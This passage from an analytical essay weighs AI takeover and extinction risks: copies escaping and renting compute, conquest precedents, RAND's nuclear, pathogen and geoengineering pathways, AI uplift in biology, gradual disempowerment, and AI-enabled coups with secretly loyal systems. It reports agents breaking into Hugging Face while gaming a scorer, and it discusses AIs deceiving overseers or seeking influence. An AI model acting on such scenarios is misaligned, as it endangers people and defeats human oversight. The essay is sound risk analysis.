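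Keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't necessarily help. Karnofsky describes a world with plenty of computers and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single AI that escaped could rent some of the spare machines, copy itself, earn money and rent more. Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts people would act on them in time. Civil wars have warning signs too, he says, and people still go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

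The weak point is Karnofsky's view that a base on a relatively modest property could hold a huge population, because computers need electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Combined with Epoch AI's earlier median, this suggests that a million digital workers would need about 75 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. Three hundred million would need over 20 gigawatts, more than ten times OpenAI's entire capacity. At that efficiency, AIs might hide a million copies behind a plausible company, but not hundreds of millions. To reach that number, they would first have to become far more efficient or, as Karnofsky expects by default, behave well while people build the data centres for them.

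The July break-in ended without much resistance. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI has said that agents kept compromising its own systems after that. Since these agents were mainly trying to fool a scoring program, the episode is weak evidence of how hard it would be to stop agents that were trying to survive.

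### Keeping the power on without people

An AI population that did survive would still need power stations, repairs and eventually new chips. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that defeating humanity would be pointless for AIs if the power then failed and they died too. To prevent that, the AIs would need robots that could drive trucks, run power plants and build more robots. The commenter guessed that at least many thousands of human-shaped robots would be needed, and that a million would probably be enough. Another commenter replied that the AIs wouldn't have to replace the whole economy at once. They could live on existing chips and salvaged parts, even if it took them thirty years to start making their own chips.

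The AIs would need a supply of robots to keep data centres running for thirty years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that people can copy software almost instantly, but building robots takes physical components, factories and workers. Human-level AIs could probably speed up the design work a great deal, but they would still depend on human labour until the factories were built and the machines arrived.

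How much this matters depends on the type of catastrophe. AIs that killed everyone before they had enough robots to replace human workers would probably destroy themselves too, so aiming for extinction at that stage would be foolish. It would make more sense for them to take power and leave people at work. Human conquerors have usually needed the people they conquered to keep farming, and AIs without bodies would depend on human workers even more.

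### Many owners and the price of war

AIs will also have many owners, and one might hope that they would keep each other in check. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that most of the world's AI computing power probably lies outside such companies' frontier work. If one company's AIs rebelled, the others would have plenty of machines to oppose them with.

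Karnofsky considers this a good answer to many frightening stories about new weapons, but not to his. He argues that if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate with each other, what matters is the total strength of AIs against the total strength of humans. That is true, but a balance of power protects people only if some powerful AIs remain on their side, and his argument starts by assuming that none do, which is the point in dispute. Critics on LessWrong asked why AIs with different goals would unite against people and not against each other. The best answer there was that they wouldn't need identical goals, since they might form a coalition because each expected to gain from it, as humans sometimes do.

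Even AIs that could win a war might prefer not to start one. Wars are risky and destructive, and AIs that are much better workers than humans could grow rich by selling their labour. They would also benefit from stable property rights, which would protect them from stronger AIs built later, and helping to rob humans would weaken those rights. Similarly, rich countries don't usually confiscate the savings of people over eighty, who could hardly stop them, partly because everyone else expects to be old one day.

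This argument is a good reason to doubt that conquest is automatic, but it applies best to AIs that can own property, expect to last and live under laws that other powerful agents enforce. Today's AIs can't own property, and companies replace them after a year or two. An AI in that position might have little to gain from the law and only a short time to act. Competition could also keep it poor, since a company can always train another AI to do the same work for less. And if humans eventually have nothing to offer, a coalition of AIs could agree to respect each other's property while taking ours. So compromise may well be better than conquest only for AIs with secure rights.

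### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Karnofsky's argument relies on numbers, but small forces have also taken over large societies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, collected three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, with at most a few thousand men, seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal and came to dominate much of the Indian Ocean trade.

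None of them was more intelligent than the people he attacked. Kokotajlo concludes that a small group can sometimes win with better technology and more strategic experience, even if its advantage is moderate, it knows little about its opponents at first and its members quarrel. Cortés, for example, had to fight a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. If the precedent holds, AIs might not need to outnumber humanity or be perfectly united.

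Disease is the most common objection. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege, and an epidemic had probably already killed the previous Inca emperor, leaving his sons to fight a civil war. Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same infections as Europeans. But Afonso took ports and sea routes and never conquered a large inland empire, so the one case without an epidemic is also the smallest conquest.

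The other main objection is that local allies did most of the fighting. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs joined the siege, and Cortés would almost certainly have lost without them. That makes the conquest less impressive as a military feat, but it may make the precedent more relevant, because the Spaniards ended up in charge despite relying on their allies for numbers. AIs without bodies would also need human allies, and they would find plenty of existing conflicts to exploit.

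Three successes also don't show how often such attempts work. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. Still, even a modest success rate would be frightening for the people in the targeted society.

### Whether the population is itself a superintelligence

Several hundred million copies that worked well together would probably count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. When Karnofsky says that superintelligence isn't necessary, he means only that no single copy has to be much more capable than a person, so he and the people who think it is necessary disagree partly about what the word means.

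The choice of word still affects how a company tests for danger. A company that tests one copy will find a competent worker, and will get the same result after buying enough chips to run a hundred million more. In July, OpenAI's agents were individually no more capable on the day they attacked Hugging Face than on the day they started. If the danger lies in the group, the company has to test groups and monitor how many copies it runs and what they can say to each other.

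Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Some problems may require a smarter mind, however many human-level minds work on them and however well they cooperate. Others mostly take labour, and a large enough population will eventually solve them. Karnofsky's AIs could plausibly handle the second kind, which includes earning money, finding software flaws and winning over allies. Whether they could also kill everyone depends on which kind of problem that is.

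## What causing mass death or extinction would demand

Killing everyone is difficult mainly because there are so many people and they live almost everywhere. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether an AI could do it anyway. RAND is an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy.

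Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American, describes an attempt to disprove the hypothesis that "No scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". The researchers examined three dangers often called existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and asked how an AI might use each to kill every human being. They did not consider whether an AI would want to. They counted only extinction, so a plan that killed nine people in ten was a failure.

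### Nuclear war

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer argues that some people would survive even if an AI launched every one. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, so the resulting "nuclear winter", a long cold spell caused by smoke blocking the sun, probably wouldn't cause extinction. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

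Edward Geist, who worked on nuclear war for an earlier RAND assessment of global risks, agrees about today's weapons. But he says in The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet* that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction "if it really wanted to". The limit is therefore the size of present stockpiles, which could grow.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises three ways the RAND team considered that AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI a part in its launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, with false messages about an enemy or faked technical data. If safeguards were weak, an AI could also take control without permission, most likely through computer networks. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints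 to cause extinction".

RAND's conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds. The Existential Risk Observatory points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the full RAND report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. RAND rules out extinction because a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't cause it, but it doesn't rule out an AI starting a nuclear war.

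### Engineered pathogens

A disease spreads by itself, so an attacker wouldn't have to reach everyone directly. The difficulty is killing the last survivors. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species.

The arithmetic is very demanding. Let $N$ be the world's population, $r$ the share of people who catch the disease and $f$ the share of those who die. The number of survivors is then

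$$S = N(1 - rf)$$

With 8.1 billion people, getting $S$ below 5,000 requires $rf$ to exceed 99.99994%. Even a disease that killed everyone who caught it would leave 8,100 survivors if one person in a million avoided infection. Some people already live on remote islands, and many more would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening.

The RAND team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably approach total lethality, but that an AI would still have to find and kill isolated groups. It would need human helpers or general-purpose robots to act in the physical world. It would also have to keep itself running, because the power and data centres it depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The team couldn't determine whether this pathway was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

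*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records a sceptic's stronger version of the point about power. The sceptic expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can survive without human infrastructure. If civilisation collapsed at that stage, the AI would die out and some humans would live. The argument depends on that order of events, and on the AI not waiting until it could do without people.

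### Geoengineering

The RAND team thinks ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either, because people could move to wherever the climate was still bearable, even the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic produced in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

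Isolation protects people from a disease, but it would not protect them here. But an AI would first have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide both its purpose and its effects from international monitoring. The team therefore thinks this could only happen deliberately.

They concluded that the scenario was "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in bringing it about. So AI seems to contribute least to the pathway they considered most clearly capable of killing everyone. The chemistry is already known, and a large country could presumably build the factories, though it would endanger itself by doing so.

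### Four requirements

The RAND team concluded that in any of the three scenarios an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to work through key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. a way to keep running with nobody left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to get people's help without being caught.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any of these would fail, though he finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Superintelligence isn't one of the four requirements. The last three are much like Sotala's crucial capabilities.

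How much intelligence an AI would need to cause mass death or extinction depends on how strongly people resist. A competent swindler can persuade a few people to help with something they don't understand. Hiding a chemical industry from every government for years is much harder, and an AI that managed it would probably have to be better at deception than any human organisation has been.

Today's systems don't appear to meet these requirements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current AI could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report predates the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that break-in suggests that some of those gaps have already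 narrowed.

Independence from human workers looks further off, but RAND warned in a separate paper on robotics that it may not require new machines, because millions of robots already in use could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Those robots would help an AI to act without human accomplices, but keeping power stations and chip factories running for decades would take far more.

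### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory objected that Vermeer and his colleagues gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It said they had tried to predict the actions of something vastly smarter than themselves, which it considered a poor method. If the objection is right, their failure to find a plan is only weak evidence about what a smarter agent could find.

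The reply also argues that the team answered the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill all their opponents. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of about nine million. An AI that gained control in a similar way could kill everyone later by any method it liked. In the discussion under the post, the reply's defender added that the AI would be in no hurry.

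Rotterdam is a weak basis for that percentage. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when German troops were already deep inside the country, so the air raid was only part of the reason the Dutch surrendered. The general point is still a good one, because an AI that took control first and left people at work would avoid the collapse that makes the pathogen scenario so difficult.

One reader of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objected that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, so the critics should first name a strategy that RAND had missed. The reply was control, which is a strategy only in the loose sense that "push the pawn through" is one in chess, since neither specifies the moves.

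It is fair to ask critics for a plan if they claim extinction is likely, since they should be able to describe at least one way it could happen. They don't need one if they claim only that RAND hasn't ruled extinction out, because there are more pathways than the three it examined. Anyone who knew a workable plan would also have a strong reason not to publish it, so the absence of one from public discussion is weak evidence that none exists.

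The RAND team has made a good case that nuclear war with today's arsenals would leave survivors, and that causing extinction would take deliberate effort that continued after society collapsed. It hasn't shown that AI can't cause extinction, and Vermeer himself writes that it is "not absurd" to say it could. The Existential Risk Observatory has shown that the numbers needed to kill everyone at once don't apply to an AI that takes control first. But it hasn't shown that an AI could take control, which is the hard part of its alternative scenario. Studies of specific weapons can't settle whether a smarter agent might have options nobody has listed, so that question needs separate treatment.

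### Mass death is much easier

Most of the obstacles to causing extinction don't apply to killing hundreds of millions of people. An attacker can ignore people on remote islands. An AI involved in the attack doesn't need to survive it, and nobody has to intend the result.

The influenza pandemic of 1918, caused by a virus that nobody designed, killed perhaps 50 million of the world's roughly 1.8 billion people. The same share of today's population would be more than 200 million. The climate scientists Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. The number who would starve is uncertain, partly because it depends on whether survivors could switch to other sources of food. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* mentions relocated crops, seaweed and protein grown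 in bioreactors, and recommends field trials to find out what would work.

Several billion deaths would also make extinction more likely. The RAND team observed that a small, disorganised population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that an attacker could combine methods so that no single method had to kill everyone.

Expert human ability may be enough to cause deaths on this scale if malicious people have it. RAND researchers thought it plausible that various people or groups could one day carry out an attack with a novel pathogen. A sceptic in *Why They Disagree* says one reason they haven't is that biological weapons are banned and could infect their users, so even capable groups avoid them. That would deter most governments, but not someone willing to die.

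### How much AI helps non-experts in biology

In Sotos's formula, the lifetime of civilisation depends heavily on how many people are able to end it. AI could therefore greatly increase the danger without inventing anything, by giving more people the abilities that trained biologists already have.

The largest public trial of this in a real laboratory found little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes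 a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. With only nine successes in total, the comparison is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely.

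When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. AI seems to have helped beginners start and get further, but seldom to finish.

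Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that much of the failure on one task happened before anyone's manual skill mattered. People who doubt the danger often explain such results by "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes only from experience at the bench. The original figures suggested that 56 people in the AI group had made the right choices on paper, of whom only 12 succeeded in the laboratory. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41%, not 21%. The models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

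By 2025, AI already greatly improved novices' performance on biology work that can be done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

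Newer models are stronger, and their makers are less confident that they are safe. In *Claude Fable 5*, its June 2026 safety report on Fable 5 and its counterpart Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again held its judgment about novel weapons "with some uncertainty". Progress isn't uniform, though. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described OpenAI's latest flagship as highly capable, with mixed changes and no distinct leap in biology.

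Well-resourced attackers with a trained team already have the practical skills that the students in the laboratory trial lacked, so advice on the remaining problems may help them more. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that Anthropic considered risky enough to block. The cases don't establish that any of the scientists meant harm, but they are a reminder that tests on beginners cover only part of the risk.

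### AI in nuclear decisions

The public evidence on nuclear weapons is thinner because governments keep their command systems secret, so researchers have to rely on simulations. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran simulated nuclear crises with three much newer models. They reasoned in sophisticated ways about their opponents, but the taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain them, and none chose to back down completely.

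A model may behave differently in a game than when advising a real government, and the government could ignore its advice. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even under that agreement, an AI could still influence the decision by choosing which reports an official sees or by judging whether a radar signal is a missile.

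That kind of influence requires very little intelligence. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. The software had no goals and no understanding of what it was reporting. If a future officer has less time, or more trust in the machine, a similar mistake could start a war.

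### Sorting the pathways by ability

The table sorts the pathways by the minimum ability each seems to require. "More than expert AI" includes requirements other than intelligence, such as robots.

| What is needed | Mass death | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People could already trigger it | Nuclear war, by decision or by mistake; a pathogen released by a skilled team | Possibly extreme greenhouse gases, if a large state made them and nobody stopped it |
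| AI at expert level | A biological attack by people who lack the training; a nuclear war that begins with AI deception | No clear case among RAND's three pathways |
| More than expert AI | Not required | Pathogens followed by the killing of isolated survivors; greenhouse gases made in secret by an AI; control first, then killing |

The placement of biological attacks by untrained people is the least certain, because it depends on how quickly AI makes up for their lack of laboratory skills. The 2025 trial suggests that AI hadn't done so by then, and nobody has published a comparable trial of current models.

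Nuclear war belongs in the top row because it requires no AI. Sotos and Kaplan are right that people can already cause some of these disasters, but they would be wrong to conclude that AI has no effect on how often one happens, because AI could make nuclear war more likely.

The extinction pathways in the bottom row have different requirements. Reaching isolated survivors mostly requires robots, energy and time, and an AI of ordinary expert ability might manage it if nobody were left to interfere. To produce something in secret or seize control, an AI would have to outwit people who were trying to stop it, unless people had already handed over control.

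## Losing control of society without a smarter opponent

People could lose control of society without being outwitted. Governments and employers have always depended on large numbers of people to grow food, keep accounts and fight, and those people could refuse. If machines did the work, refusing would achieve little. People might then lose their influence slowly, as institutions stopped needing them, or suddenly, if a small group used obedient machines to seize power. Neither route requires AIs to conspire against humanity, unlike a takeover by many coordinated copies of an AI.

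### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of the slow route in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought catastrophe would probably not follow the usual picture of a malicious machine suddenly overpowering everyone. He started from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. For example, a program can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because it can check how Bob votes, but it can't learn in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

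Companies, police forces and legislatures already try to improve numbers that stand in for what people want. Christiano expected AI to make them far better at this, until improving the numbers no longer gave people what they wanted. A police force trying to reduce complaints might learn to suppress them. In his scenario, investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded.

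For a while people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to correct unaided, and AIs trained on something measurable would take over that job too. Many people would be getting richer, so well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

The second half of Christiano's essay adds AIs that seek influence. They behave well because doing so gains them influence, and they stop when a war or disaster leaves people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. This version does involve an opponent, which has to outthink whoever screens it.

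### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the slow route its present name and a broader explanation. It argues that large institutions serve people's interests partly because people deliberately influence them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without human work and thought. The second pressure is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

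Companies pay people wages, and people spend those wages on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and people matter less as customers. Companies then have more reason to serve each other and whoever owns the machines.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and thousands of armed police and soldiers let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. An automated security force might not have let the marchers pass, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this check on governments.

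Culture has depended on people in a less obvious way, because until now a culture could last only if it kept its members alive and economically productive. The Shakers, an American religious sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. If AIs can produce and spread ideas themselves, an idea that is bad for its believers could flourish without them. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research institute Forethought, singles out this part of the argument for praise in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

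Competition drives the process. A company that keeps human managers on principle may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. Each institution's drift also makes the others harder to correct. Suppose displaced workers demand a tax on AI companies. The companies can spend their profits on lobbying, the government may by then depend on them for revenue, and AI-written media may persuade many voters that the tax is old-fashioned. Every AI involved could be doing what its designers intended, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough.

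Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Chin's flowchart of gradual loss of control shows absolute disempowerment, leading from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive.

Institutions treat people well partly because they need them, but that need isn't enough on its own. American planters needed the labour of enslaved people and treated them atrociously. Work gives people power only if they can stop doing it without terrible consequences, and in most countries that took unions, laws and votes as well as a demand for labour. Good treatment does seem to depend on being needed, though, because a strike can't succeed if the employer can easily do without the strikers.

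### A state that no longer lives on wages

Taxation shows how an institution could drift without anybody deciding that it should. Let $Y$ be national income, $s$ the share of it that goes to wages, and $t_w$ and $t_c$ the tax rates on wages and on income from capital. Tax revenue is then

$$R = Y\,[\,t_w s + t_c(1-s)\,]$$

Suppose a state taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. These rates are invented, but most countries in the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, do tax labour significantly more than capital, according to *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues). Wages start at 57% of national income, the US figure that ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, uses in its projections. AI then makes the economy grow while the share going to wages falls.

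| Stage | National income | Wages' share of income | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total tax | Wages' share of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 57% | 17 | 6 | 24 | 73% |
| Half-way | 200 | 20% | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33% |
| Nearly complete | 400 | 5% | 6 | 57 | 63 | 10% |

Total pay falls from 57 to 20, a loss of 37, while tax revenue rises by 39. The state could therefore replace all the lost pay and still fund everything it used to fund, but it might not. Before automation, a general strike cuts off most of the tax on wages and stops most of the machines. At the last stage, the machines keep running and a strike costs the state at most a tenth of its revenue. The owners of the machines supply the other nine-tenths and can threaten to move them abroad, so even a well-meaning government could start listening more to the owners.

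ITIF argues that AI won't destroy the tax base. In its model, the United States collects about $4.7 trillion in the first year, and labour's share would have to drop from 57% to roughly 52% in a single year for revenue to fall below that. Over the last 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of about 0.1 points a year. At that pace, reaching the table's last row would take more than 500 years, so the example assumes a sharp break with the past. But ITIF's argument addresses the fear that the state will run out of money. In the table, the state's revenue almost triples while its citizens lose most of their influence over it.

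A state could tax spending instead, which would keep its revenue partly dependent on ordinary people. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that consumption taxes may work well after AI displaces labour, but that human consumption may later erode as a tax base too. This could happen if an economy put a growing share of its output into chips and power stations rather than things people buy. Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026) suggests that it may then become desirable to tax the resources that very advanced AI systems accumulate. Such a tax would fund the state but would not make it depend on people again.

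Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, compares a state funded by AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for free health care and many government jobs. But citizens there can't vote their rulers out, so the comparison is better evidence that people could lose control than that they would be poor. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one. Good institutions may therefore survive a windfall if they come first, although Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except oil revenue.

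### Could owners, voters or advisers stop the drift?

People would still legally own the companies and elect the governments, but David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that this might not keep them in control. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but it mostly missed out on the new wealth. English kings once had nearly absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

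Both cases show that a legal title can outlast the power that came with it. They give less reason to worry about the owners' comfort, since many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations. Shareholders in AI companies would also own the source of the new wealth, which the aristocrats did not. Christiano gives a better reason to doubt that shareholders would stay in charge, which is that they would have to rely on AIs to tell them what their companies were doing. Even if the owners kept control, that would do little for most people, who own hardly any shares.

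Voters face a similar problem. A defeated government leaves office partly because it expects officials and soldiers to stop obeying it. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order to an automated force and find that it does not obey. Those leaders would then have little real power despite their formal authority, and electing them would have given voters little control.

Honest AI advisers could help more than Christiano's story allows. If an adviser could explain in plain language how a new law would affect people's influence in twenty years, voters could act before it was too late. This assumes that developers can train AIs to tell clients the truth even when the clients would rather hear something else. It also assumes that knowing about the problem is enough. Scientists have warned governments about climate change for decades, with only partial success, and a company director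 may believe an adviser's warning but automate anyway because the company's rivals will. Advisers might ease this competitive pressure by helping governments negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them.

Culture is the hardest case for an adviser. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), cultural disempowerment is hidden from the people it affects, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. Unlike people who lose their jobs, people whose tastes have drifted towards whatever AIs produce may not notice a loss, only that they like new things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes how the same thing could happen at work. Teams of people and AIs might produce work that departs from human values and still outcompete people working alone, because the teams are more efficient. These arguments are plausible but hard to test, because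 people could be content in either a successful culture or a captured one.

### Resistance

Many people would resist losing control of society. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, points out that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. In England, the Luddites, who were textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and American screenwriters went on strike for rules on its use. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

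Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because countries differ so much. The European Union has strong labour protections, while China's ruling party tightly controls companies and public debate. The process could therefore split, stall or reverse in some places. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI may disrupt society before the AI itself does.

This is a good objection to any account in which society declines smoothly, but a weaker objection to the outcome such an account predicts. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect. The screenwriters won concessions because studios still needed their scripts. If protest works by withholding something, it will work best early, before AI can supply the same thing. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can keep up with the others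 or persuade them to slow down too.

### Whether people could take control back

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why he thought people couldn't undo the drift if it turned out badly. Suppose people had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from trying. By then almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that didn't want the change.

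*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how such a position could arise from many local and often rational decisions to delegate, which can add up until humanity as a whole loses control, with no central authority to notice the combined effect. Humanity has been resilient partly because its many institutions tended to fail for different reasons. If most of them ran on a few similar models, they might all fail together.

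A hospital that regrets automating its accounts could probably go back within a year. After thirty years, it might find that nobody had trained as an accountant. Lost skills are slow and expensive to rebuild, but countries have rebuilt whole industries after wars. For the loss of control to be permanent, something must keep defeating attempts to recover. Christiano's 100 billion AIs would do that, but he gets them by assuming a system much more powerful than humans. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", but this is the weakest part of their argument if the AIs are merely competent and have no aims of their own.

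### Coups without supporters

A small group that wanted power would have a reason to defeat every attempt at recovery. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) discusses. Even a dictator needs people to fight, administer the country and keep the economy going. Those people can refuse, so anyone planning a coup has to win some of them over and persuade the rest that resistance is useless.

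In a recent example from South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers seemed reluctant to use force, and enough legislators got into the building to vote down the decree within three hours. Yoon later lost the presidency.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

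- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AIs that obey that one person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company builds systems that pass every safety test but will obey that person when the time comes. A government then installs them in its own army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AIs with superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

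These routes require different levels of AI capability. With open loyalty, the machines only have to do the work of the soldiers and clerks they replace. A coup in a capital city may need only a few thousand of them, though they would need robot bodies that could hold a building. Secret loyalty requires more, because the AI has to behave normally under inspection and then recognise the right moment to act. Exclusive access relies on superhuman ability by definition, but only in a few of the fields that Sotala calls crucial capabilities. The paper is mainly about AI that is more broadly capable than humans, so it doesn't present the danger as one that today's systems already pose.

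Coups may be easier to prevent than gradual drift, because governments know what they are looking for. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that companies check their models for hidden loyalties. Engineers could also build military AIs that refuse illegal orders, which would hinder a plotter as Yoon's soldiers did. But anyone who can rewrite the software can remove the refusal from a thousand robots much faster than they could win over a thousand soldiers.

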